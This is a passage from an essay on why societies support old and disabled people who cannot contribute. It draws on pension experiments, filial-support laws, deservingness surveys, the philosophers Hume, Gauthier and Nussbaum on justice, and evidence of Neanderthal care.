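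Güth, Sutter and colleagues (2001), in *Family Versus Public Solidarity*, ran a simpler game with 108 students in Innsbruck, who could support only their "parent". Players gave 33% of their income when the pension tax was 5%. When the tax rose to 25%, they gave 31% if everyone had the same income and 25% if incomes were unequal, but only the drop with unequal incomes was statistically significant. Old players still gained overall. On these averages, their total income rose from about 9 units to 12 with equal incomes and to 11 with unequal ones. Under the lower tax, rich players also gave a larger share of their income to poor parents (34%) than to rich ones (24%).

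The "families" in both experiments were groups of strangers, so affection between parent and child can't explain the giving. Real children might cut back less than the players did because they love their parents, or they might cut back more because they notice when their parents no longer need the money.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed on whether public support displaces family support. Alessandro Cigno and Furio Rosati concluded in 1996 that larger public pensions did displace it, while Harald Künemund and Martin Rein found no sign of this in 1999. The SHARE data suggest that public services reduce the hours children spend on care. Danish and Dutch children who helped their parents in 2007 gave less than 11 hours a month on average, compared with more than 33 in Italy, Spain and Greece. In the later data on frail parents, Danish children were about as likely to help as Italian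 ones (25% and 23%). The Netherlands, which spends the most on public long-term care, may be an exception, since only 5% of Dutch children in the 2007 sample helped.

### Laws that oblige children to pay

Some governments legally require adult children to support their parents. Since 1996, Singaporeans aged 60 or over who can't support themselves have been able to ask a tribunal to make their children pay them an allowance. An Indian law of 2007 gives parents a similar claim. It also lets childless old people claim support from relatives who stand to inherit their property, which makes the support that a strategic bequest is meant to encourage a legal duty.

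In China, a revised law that took effect in July 2013 requires people who live apart from their aged parents to visit or contact them often. On the day it took effect, a court in Wuxi ordered a woman to visit her 77-year-old mother at least once every two months.

In Pennsylvania, a business can claim the cost of a parent's care from an adult child. An appeals court ruled in 2012 that John Pittas had to pay a nursing home about $93,000 for the care of his mother, who had moved to Greece. The home could pursue him alone even though she had a husband and two other adult children. The case was mainly about who should pay the bill rather than about neglect.

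Cigno points out that laws obliging parents to support their children suggest that instinct isn't always enough. The same must be true of children's feelings for their parents. But a government might oblige children to support their parents because a small minority neglect them, or because it wants to spend less on the old. Singapore's tribunal for parents' maintenance claims has received at most a few hundred applications a year. That could mean neglect is rare, or that few parents can bear to take their children to court.

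These laws also have exceptions similar to the one in Cigno's family rules. Singapore's tribunal can reduce or refuse the allowance if the parent abandoned, abused or neglected the child, and Pennsylvania exempts people whose parents abandoned them for ten years of their childhood. Because the duty depends on the parent's past behaviour as well as need, legislators seem to have thought of support as something parents earn by bringing up their children.

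### Old people without children

Some family care is part of an exchange, but the evidence doesn't suggest that most of it is. A daughter who washes her mother out of love expects nothing in return that her mother could withhold, so premise 3 is true of her. Her mother needs no leverage to keep receiving care as long as the love lasts and the daughter can manage the work.

This protection depends on having a family. Of the 33,132 Europeans over 50 who took part in SHARE in 2007, 3,178 said they had no children, almost one in ten. Haberkern and Szydlik compared 11 European countries in *State care provision, societal opinion and children's care of older parents* and found that some parents in need received no care from their children, and that the proportion who did receive it varied widely between countries.

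Love for one's own parents does not by itself explain why people pay taxes to support other people's. In Tabellini's model, a cleaner votes for everyone's pension because her mother gets one too. She has no such reason to vote for the care of a profoundly disabled man whose parents have died and who has no siblings, so if she does, her reason isn't kinship.

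## Moral norms about need, blame and past contribution

A taxpayer may help pay for the care of a profoundly disabled man with no relatives only because she thinks someone ought to look after him. If so, all four premises of the argument hold in his case, and her support is a commitment that doesn't rest on dependence.

But most people have fairly definite views about who deserves help, and they feel a duty to help only those people.

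### Five criteria

Wim van Oorschot, a Dutch sociologist, proposed in 2000 that people judge claims for help by five criteria:

- Control: whether people are to blame for their situation. A man who hurt his back in a car accident does better than one whose back hurts because he is overweight.
- Attitude: whether they seem grateful. A claimant who thanks the clerk does better than one who shouts at her.
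- Reciprocity: whether they have given something in return. A retired bus driver who paid contributions for forty years does well.
- Identity: whether they belong to "us". A neighbour born in the same town does better than a recent immigrant.
- Need: how badly off they are. A widow with no savings does better than a widow with three flats to let.

Gratitude matters most when people haven't earned their benefits, because it acts as a kind of substitute for contributing. Someone with a profound disability from birth has no past contributions and may be unable to express gratitude, so their claim to support rests mainly on their need and on not being to blame for it.

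Van Oorschot (2006) used the European Values Study, a large survey from 1999 and 2000, to compare attitudes to old people, sick and disabled people, unemployed people and immigrants. Europeans of different countries and classes ranked the groups in that order, with old people first. Later studies have mostly found the same order.

This ranking doesn't show which criterion matters, because old people do well on several at once. It also doesn't show that morality matters, because a selfish person who wanted insurance might rank the groups in the same order. Nearly everyone expects to grow old, many people fear becoming disabled, fewer expect a long spell of unemployment, and hardly any natives expect to become immigrants. Experiments that change one fact about a claimant at a time are more useful.

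### The unlucky and the lazy

In *Who Deserves Help?*, Petersen, Sznycer and colleagues (2012) trace these judgements back to hunting and gathering. A forager who killed a large animal had more meat than his family could eat and no good way to store it, while his neighbour might have caught nothing for days. The successful hunter lost little by sharing, and he benefited if the neighbour shared when their luck reversed. But sharing also allowed cheats to eat other people's meat without trying to find their own.

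Petersen (2012) argues in *Social Welfare as Small‐Scale Help* that modern voters apply an inherited psychology to strangers on benefits, and don't simply learn their attitudes from their culture. On this account, natural selection gave people compassion for those who try and fail, and anger at those who don't try. Effort was a better guide than results, since even good hunters often came home with nothing.

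Petersen's team tested the idea on 207 Danish political science students, each of whom imagined a man on social welfare. One group learned nothing else about him. Another read that he had always had a regular job, had suffered an injury at work and was very motivated to return. The last group read that he was fit and healthy, had never had a regular job and was not motivated to get one. The students then said whether the authorities should make his "activation requirements" stricter (these are duties such as job training) and whether they often felt anger or compassion towards people like him. These are the average answers, where 0 means complete disagreement and 1 complete agreement:

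| | Stricter requirements | Anger | Compassion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky man | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| No details | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Lazy man | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The two emotions statistically accounted for about half of the extra strictness towards the lazy man, and for a smaller part of the leniency towards the unlucky one. Left-wing students were far more lenient than right-wing ones when they had no details about the man. Once they knew whether he was unlucky or lazy, their politics made no clear difference, though with about 70 students in each group the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

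*Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare* (Aarøe and Petersen, 2014) describes a similar experiment with about 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Danes. Americans were more sceptical than Danes of a welfare recipient they knew nothing about, partly because they were more likely to assume he was lazy. When both groups were given extra details about him, their answers were almost the same. The link between blame and support isn't confined to rich countries. In 48 of the 49 countries that Petersen and colleagues checked in the World Values Survey, people who attributed poverty to laziness were more opposed to government efforts to reduce it.

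These results show that people everywhere care about laziness. They are weaker evidence that the concern is innate, because any society that shares food or money has good reason to teach its children to dislike freeloaders. People also differ in how much they care. *Deservingness heuristics drive redistributive choices, but weights on recipient effort vary* reports an experiment in which participants could give away money they had earned. Most considered both the recipient's need and effort, but some gave effort much more weight than others did.

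The Danish experiment also can't show which trait influenced the students, because its two men differ in work record, health, blame for their situation and willingness to work. The unlucky man has contributed in the past and plans to contribute again, so helping him is a reasonable investment even for a selfish forager.

Support for people who will never contribute is much harder for the theory to explain. If compassion evolved to direct help towards people who would later return it, someone permanently unable to produce food should have attracted little. Petersen's team accepts this and predicts that chronic incompetence will, if anything, make people less willing to help. In their surveys, Danes and Americans who thought welfare recipients unintelligent felt no more compassion for them than other respondents did, and if anything slightly less. But low intelligence is a poor stand-in for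 profound disability, and disabled people come second in the European ranking, which would be odd if compassion closely followed the prospect of repayment.

The theory can still hold if emotions respond to outward signs rather than to the actual chance of getting something back. Someone who plainly can't work shows no sign of shirking and so provokes no anger. In 2017 Petersen and Carsten Jensen proposed something similar, that people automatically treat the sick as deserving, with little regard to anything else about them. Compassion for people who have never contributed would then resemble love for a frail parent, which persists even when it no longer serves the purpose it evolved for.

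### Blame outweighs work history

Most retirees have contributed and are not blamed for needing support, so either norm could explain why people support them. In *Disabled but not deserving?*, Baumberg Geiger (2021) separated the effects of the two norms by asking nearly 4,000 people in Britain and Norway to read short descriptions of out-of-work claimants, with details that varied at random. They rated how much each claimant deserved government support on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how much each detail changed the rating.

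| Detail | Disabled claimant | Unemployed claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Steady work history, not a weak one | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Aged 60, not 25 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Sick note and diagnosis, not neither | +1.3 | |
| Back pain from being overweight, not from a car accident | −1.8 | |
| Schizophrenia linked to drugs, not to trauma | −1.1 | |
| Sacked for misconduct, not blameless | | −2.0 |

For disabled claimants, blame mattered roughly three to five times as much as work history. The highest-rated description, at 9.4, was of a blameless wheelchair user with a diagnosis, no prospect of a job and a lifetime of work behind them. On these estimates, the same person with a weak work history would score about 9.0. Even a weak work history includes some work, so the estimates don't directly test attitudes to people who have never worked, but they suggest that disabled claimants would lose little support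 by never having worked.

Baumberg Geiger's results also count against parts of Petersen's account. Jensen and Petersen had found that blame affects judgements of sick people much less than judgements of the unemployed, but Baumberg Geiger found a large effect on both, and suggests that the new descriptions made the blame more obvious. Details about a claimant also don't always remove political and national differences. Right-wing respondents reacted more strongly than left-wing ones to signs that someone was undeserving, and Britons reacted more strongly than Norwegians when the claimant was disabled.

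Past contribution matters more when the benefit is a pension. In *The ethnic penalty in welfare deservingness*, Naumann, Brinkmann and Möhring (2024) asked 4,493 Germans in 2019 what monthly pension an imaginary 66-year-old should receive. The researchers varied the pensioner's name, past earnings, years of contributions, number of children and whether a partner also relied on the pension. Earnings and years of contributions had the largest effects. For example, an average past income of €800 a month instead of €400 raised the preferred pension by €153.

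But Germans also wanted to give a pension to people who had never paid in. For a German with no contributions, the preferred amount was about €660 or €810 a month, depending on the estimation method. Germany had no minimum pension at the time, and such a person had to claim means-tested social assistance. Naumann's team points out that some respondents may have had that assistance in mind. Still, the descriptions didn't say why the person hadn't worked, so respondents supported this minimum without knowing whether the pensioner was to blame.

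At the high end of the scale, the public would have given slightly less than €2,000 to someone entitled to €2,500 under the actual rules. Overall, each extra euro of earned pension raised the amount people thought fair by only about 50 cents. Respondents treated need as a reason for a minimum and contributions as a reason for paying more than the minimum. Under such a norm, someone who had never contributed would receive enough to survive and stay housed, but little more.

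### Generosity with real money

*Solidarity and Discrimination Within and Between Generations* (Riedl, Schmeets and Werner, 2025) reports a 2018 experiment in which Dutch adults could give away real money, rather than award hypothetical sums to imaginary pensioners. The researchers paired participants anonymously. There was a 50% chance that both members of a pair would win €80, a 10% chance that neither would, and a 40% chance that only one would. Before knowing the outcome, each participant decided how much of the €80 to give to a partner who won nothing, with separate decisions for a young partner (16 to 34), a middle-aged one (35 to 64) and an old one (65 or over). One pair in ten then got the money.

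What people gave had no effect on what they would receive, so a purely selfish player would have given nothing, but only 6% did that. The average gift was €31, or 39% of the winnings, and the most common choice was an equal split.

| Giver | To a young partner | To a middle-aged partner | To an old partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | €33 | €28 | €30 |
| Middle-aged | €30 | €32 | €34 |
| Old | €27 | €27 | €36 |

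More than half of each age group treated all ages alike. Among the rest, young and old people tended to favour their own group, and old people did so most strongly. Middle-aged people gave the most to the old, mainly because of participants between 50 and 64, who may already have been thinking of themselves as nearly old. On the whole, people of working age were about as generous to the old as to each other. (The old players were no needier than the others, so the extra money they received from the middle-aged must reflect something about age itself.)

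Participants also said whether they would give up some income to support old people. Those who had given more to old partners were only slightly more likely to say yes, a difference that was not statistically significant. For young people the link was clear. Participants whose average gift was €10 higher had donated about €27 more to charity in the previous year, but they volunteered hardly any more. So what people say about supporting the old poorly predicts who will pay, even though most people in the experiment gave something.

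This was a small windfall, which people may share more readily than their wages. Only 693 of the 6,000 people invited completed the study, too, and generous people may be more willing to take part in a study about sharing. (The researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and income, but they couldn't adjust for kindness.)

*Altruism and fairness in a public pension system* (Van der Heijden, Nelissen and Verbon, 1997) reports a survey from January 1994 in which Dutch adults graded several versions of the public pension from 1 to 10. In one version, workers paid lower contributions and saved the difference, which left current pensioners worse off. Young and middle-aged people gave higher grades to versions in which other generations had more income, and also cared whether pensions were in fair proportion to contributions. Old people seemed less altruistic. The effects of these motives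 were fairly small. Together with people's own income and a few personal details, they explained less than a tenth of the variation in young people's grades and less than a quarter in middle-aged people's.

Both Dutch studies fit the laboratory pension games, in which much of the giving had nothing to do with expecting a return.

### Outsiders get less

In the German pension survey, respondents preferred a pension about €70 a month lower for someone with a Turkish name than for someone with a German one. The names varied independently of everything else, so differences in work records can't explain the gap. A pensioner with a Turkish name would have needed about two more years of work at an average income to offset it, and the penalty was no smaller for people who had contributed a lot. The penalty was around €200 among voters of the radical right party AfD and too small to detect reliably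 among voters of the Greens and the Left. Some respondents may have assumed that Turkish pensioners would move abroad and spend their money there. Spending abroad was also one of the reasons the US Supreme Court gave for letting Congress stop Ephram Nestor's pension.

Reeskens and van der Meer (2019) found much the same for unemployment benefits in an experiment with 23,000 Dutch respondents. The three details that most reduced the benefit respondents wanted to grant were foreign origin, little effort to find work and blame for losing the last job. Respondents granted less to immigrants who did everything right than to natives who did the same. *Out-group Penalties in Refugee Assistance* describes a similar preference in donations of money. The 4,087 Italians surveyed could donate to refugees from Ukraine, refugees from African countries or other Italians, and they gave most to other Italians.

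People seem less willing to defend identity as a criterion openly. In *Why deservingness theory needs qualitative research*, Laenen, Rossetti and van Oorschot analysed group discussions about welfare in three countries with different welfare systems. Participants argued about control, reciprocity and need, but not about attitude or identity. They may have thought it improper to say that foreigners should get less, or they may apply the identity criterion without noticing.

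Retirees and disabled people who were born in a country usually meet the criterion of membership without effort. But this depends on how other people classify them, and nothing they do can guarantee that others will keep seeing them as members.

### Claimants who have to prove it

A norm of helping people who can't work gives everyone else a reason to pretend they can't, so supporters look for proof. In Baumberg Geiger's British and Norwegian survey, a sick note alone raised a disabled claimant's rating by 0.7 points, and a sick note with a diagnosis raised it by 1.3. Claimants whose conditions are easy to see were also rated higher. Compared with a wheelchair user, someone with schizophrenia scored 0.9 points lower, someone with back pain 1.1 lower and someone with depression 2.5 lower. Telling respondents whether a claimant could get a job made almost no difference (0.2 points), apparently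 because they preferred to judge from the condition.

Suspicion of faking probably explains some of this gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the conditions also differ in seriousness and blame. Governments have made use of this suspicion. Baumberg Geiger notes that several justified cuts to disability benefits by promising to protect the "truly deserving" and target the rest. Britain's 2025 cut to Universal Credit followed this pattern by sparing new claimants with severe lifelong conditions.

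People with profound disabilities who have never worked fare rather well under these norms, because few people suspect them of faking. People whose conditions are invisible or come and go face more suspicion, including many who worked for years before they became ill. Within disability benefits, a past contributor with depression can therefore be less secure than someone with a profound disability who has never worked.

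### High regard and low incomes

People who rank disabled claimants among the most deserving don't necessarily pay them enough to live on. According to Eurostat, about 29% of disabled adults in the European Union were at risk of poverty or social exclusion in 2022, compared with about 18% of other adults. Part of this gap arises because the measure also counts people under 65 in households where hardly anyone works. But income figures don't include the extra cost of equipment, transport and care, so a disabled person just above the poverty line may be worse off than a healthy person just below it.

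In the United States, disabled people's benefits depend partly on their past contributions. Disabled workers who had paid enough Social Security tax received an average of about $1,580 a month in early 2025. Disabled people who haven't paid enough can apply for Supplemental Security Income, which requires no work record but is only for people with very little money. Its maximum federal payment to a single person in 2025 was $967 a month, about a quarter below the federal poverty guideline. A single recipient can't have more than $2,000 in savings, a limit that hasn't changed since 1989.

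The American system resembles the preferences in the German survey, with a minimum for everyone and more for those who paid in, except that the American minimum is below what the government regards as enough to live on. The survey evidence that work history hardly affects how deserving a disabled person seems is therefore a poor guide to benefit levels. Voters may agree that someone deserves help without checking how much that person gets, and inflation can reduce the real value of a fixed limit for decades without anyone voting for a cut.

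### Commitment or preference

A taxpayer who supports disabled strangers because she thinks it is right is keeping a commitment, but if her support depends on guilt or compassion, it could end when those feelings fade. A preference for helping would protect these strangers as well as a commitment does today, but it might be gone in twenty years.

The general rule that people in need through no fault of their own should get help seems durable. It appears in countries with very different welfare systems, and the ranking of groups has stayed much the same. Beliefs about who fits the rule change much more easily. In the Danish experiment, a few short sentences about an imaginary man moved support for stricter requirements from 0.35 to 0.77. A politician can therefore build support for cutting disability benefits by persuading voters that many claimants aren't really disabled, even if those voters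 still want to help disabled people.

How much people give may also depend on what they expect from others. In the Dutch experiment, participants expected to receive about €25 on average, but the average gift was €31. Young people misjudged each other the most, expecting €20 from other young people, who gave them €33. Participants who expected less also gave less. This may only mean that generous people assume others are like themselves. But if people give partly because they think others do, support for the old could shrink because people came to underestimate each other's generosity, even if no one cared less about the old.

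Institutions slow the loss of support when public sympathy falls. A benefit that parliament has enacted continues until it is repealed, so it can outlast a temporary drop in sympathy, and a medical assessment can protect a claimant whose neighbours suspect faking. Retirees can also point to their past contributions, while people who have never contributed depend much more on others continuing to believe that their need is real and that nobody is to blame for it. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be unjust to stop supporting them.

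## Whether justice is owed to those who can neither contribute nor retaliate

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species living among humans that could reason but was so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us suffer for mistreating it. Hume thought justice wouldn't restrain us in dealing with these creatures, and that they could have no rights or property against us. He thought the "laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but that their only protection would be our "compassion and kindness".

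Hume used "justice" mostly to mean the rules about property and promises. So he was saying only that the weak have no claim they could insist on, not that people may be cruel to them.

### How Hume's argument works

Hume led up to the creatures with several other imaginary cases. If food and shelter were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother with property. If everyone loved strangers as much as themselves, nobody would need promises. A good man who fell among ruffians would have to grab any weapon he could find, whoever owned it. In each case the rules of justice stop being useful, and Hume concluded that they stop binding people too. The argument about the creatures then goes roughly as follows:

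1. Rules of justice bind people only because, and only where, keeping them is useful to the public.
2. They are useful between two parties only if each could cause the other trouble, so that both gain from restraint.
3. The weak creatures can't cause us any trouble.
4. So the rules are useless between us and them, and don't bind us.

Hume's argument depends largely on who belongs to "the public". Property rights would be extremely useful to the creatures, so Hume can call such rights "totally useless" only by leaving the creatures' interests out. He does this on the ground that dealings between such unequal parties don't amount to a society. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that the creatures are rational enough to obey orders, hand over their possessions and resent their position, but they neither take part in the conventions of justice nor benefit from them.

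Hume's creatures could be productive, since masters with absolute command could put them to work, but they lack the power to refuse. Productive leverage requires both useful work and the ability to withhold it, and Hume's argument depends entirely on the second.

Hume's own examples were people who worked. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that the Indians were too weak to make their resentment felt, and that Europeans then threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He added that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, although women could usually charm their way to a share of men's rights. The word "imagine" suggests he thought the Europeans had misjudged the gap in strength. But under his argument, anyone who really is that weak has no rights and must depend on kindness, which by his own account Europeans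 had not shown the Indians.

Retirees who vote are unlike these creatures because they can retaliate at the polls. A profoundly disabled adult with no family is much closer, though many such people can't reason as the creatures can.

### Gauthier's bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier gave the modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He tried to derive morality from self-interest, as the rules that self-interested people would agree to because each is better off with them. Philosophers call this approach contractarianism. *Disability and Contractual Expectations* contrasts it with contractualism, the tradition of Immanuel Kant, which bases morality on principles that people could reasonably accept.

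Suppose four farmers grow 10 units of food each, and a fifth person can grow 2 but needs 6. If the farmers make up the difference, each loses 1 unit and gets nothing in return, so they wouldn't agree to the arrangement, though she would. Gauthier accepted that a contract would exclude such people. Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, quotes him as saying that people who lower the average level of well-being are "not party to the moral relationships grounded by a contractarian theory". He also thought that talk of enabling disabled people to live productive lives hid the awkward fact that the services could cost more than anything those people would ever produce.

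The theory leaves out the fifth person because the others have nothing to gain from her. Eggers explains that her inability to understand or sign an agreement is not the reason, since the agreement is purely hypothetical and nobody ever signs it.

Gauthier saw no such problem with the old, because they "have paid for their benefits by earlier productive activity". This needs defending, since a selfish person gains nothing by repaying someone who has already finished working. Gauthier's general answer was that people who reliably keep bargains get more chances to make them. Suppose an employer offers a young worker low wages now and a pension later. The work is worth 10 to the employer and the pension will cost 4, so an honest employer gains 6. A dishonest one gains 10 if the worker doesn't detect the dishonesty and nothing if she does. Dishonesty therefore has the higher expected gain only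 if the chance of being found out is below 40%. Gauthier concluded that rational people would make themselves trustworthy, and would then pay when the time came, even though defaulting would be cheaper.

If this is right, even a theory built on self-interest can justify a commitment to keep supporting past contributors after others stop depending on them. The argument assumes that people are fairly good at spotting cheats. But it gives no reason to support people who have never contributed, because nobody ever needed to win their trust.

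### Claims that don't depend on contributing

In 1990 the philosopher Allen Buchanan contrasted justice as reciprocity, in which only people who can contribute to the common product have claims on it, with subject-centred justice, in which people have claims because of something about themselves, such as their needs. This contrast puts Hume's first premise in question, because it means usefulness needn't be the only source of justice.

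An example shows why many people side with the second idea. A woman who uses a wheelchair could do work worth $50,000 more than her wages if her employer installed a lift. Gauthier's bargainers have a reason to include her if the lift costs $20,000, but not if it costs $80,000. It seems odd that her moral standing should depend on that price.

A contractarian can answer that the price of lifts does at least affect whether other people have a reason to cooperate with her. Subject-centred theories have to start by assuming that persons matter, and someone who doesn't already accept this may ask why he should. I don't think many philosophers regard this as a minor drawback.

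Brian Barry rejected justice as mutual advantage because the strong can often gain more by dominating the weak than by cooperating with them, and in those cases the theory gives no grounds for objecting (Lister, 2010, *Justice and Reciprocity*).

Buchanan also saw limits to what society should do for people who can't take part in its main activities. In a book published in 2000, he and his co-authors compared a society redesigned to include everyone with a family that plays only card games a small child can follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) replies that a society can play many games at once, and that nobody can play all of them.

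### Sesha Kittay

Martha Nussbaum builds her case around real people, including Sesha Kittay, who was then in her late twenties and had severe cerebral palsy and intellectual disability from birth. Sesha loved music and pretty dresses, and hugged her parents. She would never walk, talk or read. Other people had to wash, dress and feed her, and she would never repay the cost of this care.

Nussbaum argues mainly against John Rawls, whose theory she considers the strongest of its kind. Rawls asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, race or sex. But his choosers do know that their abilities fall within the normal range. He left care for people with severe disabilities to a later stage, when legislators would know what it cost, and he admitted that his theory might fail on this point.

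Nussbaum argues that Rawls left out people who cannot contribute because he still saw society as a deal for mutual advantage between rough equals, who have no reason to admit someone who will only cost them money. She therefore denies that mutual advantage is the whole purpose of living together. In her own theory, a just society guarantees every citizen a minimum level of certain capabilities, whatever that citizen produces.

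She gives two reasons. Sesha has a dignity of her own as a needy human animal, and people's own good in fact includes the good of vulnerable people around them. If a whole population became indifferent to Sesha, only the first reason would still apply.

The philosopher Eva Kittay, Sesha's mother, criticizes the idea of society as an association of equals. Everyone starts life completely dependent on others, and many people end it that way. A theory about independent adults who cooperate "over a complete life" therefore leaves out part of everyone's life. It also overlooks carers, who have less time to earn and less bargaining power because they look after someone who can't return the help.

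Gauthier could accept most of these facts. A bargain between selfish adults can cover infants, who will produce later, and the old, who produced earlier. It leaves out only people like Sesha. Kittay's observation can help her only if it works as a moral argument. Every bargainer survived infancy because someone gave them care they had done nothing to earn, so it would be strange if people owed each other only what they had bargained for.

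### The best contractarian answers

Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that even a "tough crowd" of selfish bargainers would provide for disabled people, because they and those they love are likely to need such help. This argument covers accidents, illness and old age well. It also covers many people disabled from birth, since their parents are among the bargainers and can refuse to cooperate with a society that abandons their children.

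Nussbaum objects that, on this argument, a disabled person matters only because some productive person cares about her. In practice, the argument also gives no protection to a disabled man who has outlived his family.

Insurance could fill that gap if people had bought it before they knew whether they would be born disabled. Samuel Freeman suggests that contractarians borrow an idea from Ronald Dworkin, who asked what disability insurance people would buy if they didn't know their own risk. Suppose one person in 200 is born unable to work and has 1 unit of food, while everyone else has 9, and wellbeing is again the square root of what a person eats. People who didn't know which of these they would be would want to raise the disabled person to about 9 units, which would take about 0.04 units from each of the others.

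The result is less generous if she needs three units to get the benefit that others get from one. The same calculation then raises her to only about three units, which leaves her wellbeing at 1 while everyone else's is 3. More cautious people would buy more cover, but if they cared only about the worst-off person, they would go on spending huge sums on ever smaller improvements to her life, which Lister finds unreasonable.

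The theorist also has to decide whose lives the people choosing the principles of justice might turn out to lead. They will protect Sesha, the philosopher Eva Kittay's severely disabled daughter, if they might turn out to be her, but not if they know they will be workers. A theorist who lets them imagine being Sesha has decided that she counts before any bargaining starts. This is why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nussbaum doubts that Rawls's theory would still be a contract theory if it dropped the assumption that everyone can reciprocate.

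*Justice through Trust* (Silvers and Francis, 2005) treats the social contract as a way of building trust rather than as a bargain. Many people who can't bargain can still trust others and be trusted by them. A society in which nobody has to fear becoming an outsider should also be more stable. But this gives selfish people a reason to include others only if they can imagine being excluded themselves. In Hume's example of rational creatures too weak to resist humans, the humans have no such reason, because they know they will never become one of the creatures.

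Lister keeps the requirement of reciprocity but doesn't hold an inability to contribute against anyone. Someone who could do their part but refuses is treating others as inferiors, whereas someone who can't do it disrespects nobody and so keeps a full claim to a share. On this view Hume's creatures would have rights, because they can reason and could respect others' claims. Someone who has never been able to grasp the idea of fairness might not. Lister accepts this, but says such people are still owed humane treatment, if not justice. A retiree with dementia could keep the claim she had before.

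Jonathan Quong argues that everyone has a duty to aid people in serious need, and that governments may tax people to make sure they fulfil it. On this view, Sesha could have an enforceable claim to care even if justice in the narrow sense didn't apply to her.

### What people owe and what they keep paying

These arguments are about whether people owe support to those who can't contribute. Whether people believe they owe it, and whether that belief is enough to keep the support going, are separate questions.

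If Nussbaum is right, the women in Hume's example had a claim to property even in countries where hardly any man thought so. In the surveys, Europeans rank disabled people high among those who deserve help, yet many disabled people remain poor. A selfish worker may fund pensions for decades only because he hopes to receive one, without believing that he owes old people anything.

Hume's and Nussbaum's theories of justice therefore don't predict how a society will treat its weakest members. Hume could be right about justice even if the weak creatures lived comfortably for centuries under kind masters. A society could also agree with Nussbaum and still let Sesha starve, which would not make her theory wrong.

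Even if everyone sincerely believes they owe support to people who cannot contribute, they may not provide it, because people's willingness to act on such a belief often depends on what others do. Lister quotes Rawls's remark that "each person's willingness to contribute is contingent upon the contribution of others". Suppose ten taxpayers all think they owe support to a disabled neighbour, and each will pay if at least seven of the other nine do. If they expect each other to pay, all ten will. If each expects only five others to pay, nobody will, although they all still think they owe support. A compulsory tax solves this problem by assuring each of them that the rest will pay, as long as enough of them keep supporting the tax.

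Voters who regard support as kindness can cut it without thinking they have wronged anyone, but if they regard it as a right, they have to justify the cut to the person who loses it. Roosevelt had this in mind when he gave workers a record of their contributions.

Hume thought that even rights between equals no longer applied in extreme need. He argued that people may seize whatever will keep them alive after a shipwreck, and that no one can expect the citizens of a starving city to die out of respect for property.

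## Care and abandonment under scarcity

Hume imagined a starving city, but many real groups have had to decide whether to keep feeding people who couldn't feed themselves. Some fed them for years, while others left them behind or killed them. These cases test the explanations harder than pension budgets do, because the supporters often had little to spare.

### Two disabled Neanderthals

Shanidar 1 is the skeleton of a Neanderthal man who lived about 50,000 years ago in what is now northern Iraq and died aged 40 to 50. An injury had crushed his left eye socket, his right arm ended above the elbow, and damage to his right knee and foot made him walk abnormally. *External auditory exostoses and hearing loss in the Shanidar 1 Neandertal* (Trinkaus and Villotte, 2017) reports that bony growths had bridged his right ear canal and narrowed the left one, so he was probably deaf in his right ear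 and hard of hearing in his left.

Many archaeologists think other people must have helped the Neanderthal Shanidar 1, but wild apes survive some of the same injuries alone. Apes that lose a hand in a snare can still climb and find food, though less well than others. According to Science News' *Care-Worn Fossils*, David DeGusta raised a similar objection about a diseased Neanderthal jaw from France. He had found equally bad tooth loss and bone disease in wild monkeys and apes, and nobody thinks healthy apes keep those animals alive. Trinkaus and Villotte accept that several of Shanidar 1's injuries wouldn't by themselves have required help. They base their case on the combination of injuries, and especially on his hearing loss, since a lone forager who couldn't hear a large carnivore would have been in serious danger.

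Dettwyler (1991), in *Can paleopathology provide evidence for “compassion”?*, argues that even if others did help a disabled person, a skeleton can't reveal their motives or how well they treated him. Researchers also tend to consider only a person's body when judging what he could contribute. A one-armed man might keep a fire going, watch children or remember where to find water in a dry year. Shanidar 1 may therefore have had something to offer in return for help, and he had probably contributed a good deal before his injuries.

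A disabled child is a better test, because a child has had little chance to contribute. *The child who lived* (Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a fragment of a child's ear bone from Cova Negra, a cave near Valencia in Spain. The child was probably at least six years old and had inner ear malformations that would have caused severe hearing loss and attacks of vertigo. Of the syndromes the team considered, only Down syndrome fitted all the malformations.

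A Neanderthal child with Down syndrome lived for six years, which is a long time to survive with the condition without medicine. *Cases of trisomy 21 and trisomy 18 among historic and prehistoric individuals* reports genetic tests on 9,855 people from the past, which identified seven with Down syndrome, none of whom lived beyond 16 months. Conde-Valverde and colleagues also mention a wild chimpanzee with the condition, who lived for 23 months with care from her mother and elder sister and died after her sister stopped helping. The researchers argue that a Neanderthal mother, who had to move around a lot, would likewise have needed help from others in her group.

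The evidence is limited, because the diagnosis is based on one bone, without DNA, from a disturbed layer that nobody has dated. Based on the shape of the ear, the estimated probability that the child was a Neanderthal is 94%. If the diagnosis is right, people cared for a child who could give them nothing at the time. But they may have been the child's relatives, and they couldn't have known what the child would be able to do at fifteen. The find is therefore evidence against immediate repayment as the motive, but hardly any evidence against kinship.

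### Old people with something to offer

Living societies provide much more detail about how groups with few resources treat the weak. Leo Simmons's 1945 survey is still the usual starting point. In most groups that lived by hunting and gathering, people shared food and the old received a portion. Baker and Jacobsen relate that on the Pacific atoll of Pukapuka, old people also controlled the distribution and could keep the belly fat and internal organs for themselves. Food taboos reserved other delicacies for them.

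Old herders and farmers relied more on what they owned, and Simmons called property rights "lifesavers for the aged". Neighbours also feared some old people, who they believed could cause disease as well as cure it. Sokolovsky's *Status of Older People* retells an Australian Aboriginal myth in which hunters share out a turtle and give an old woman only a flipper. She complains that there's no fat on it, calls the men greedy, and sends a plague that kills everyone except one man and one woman.

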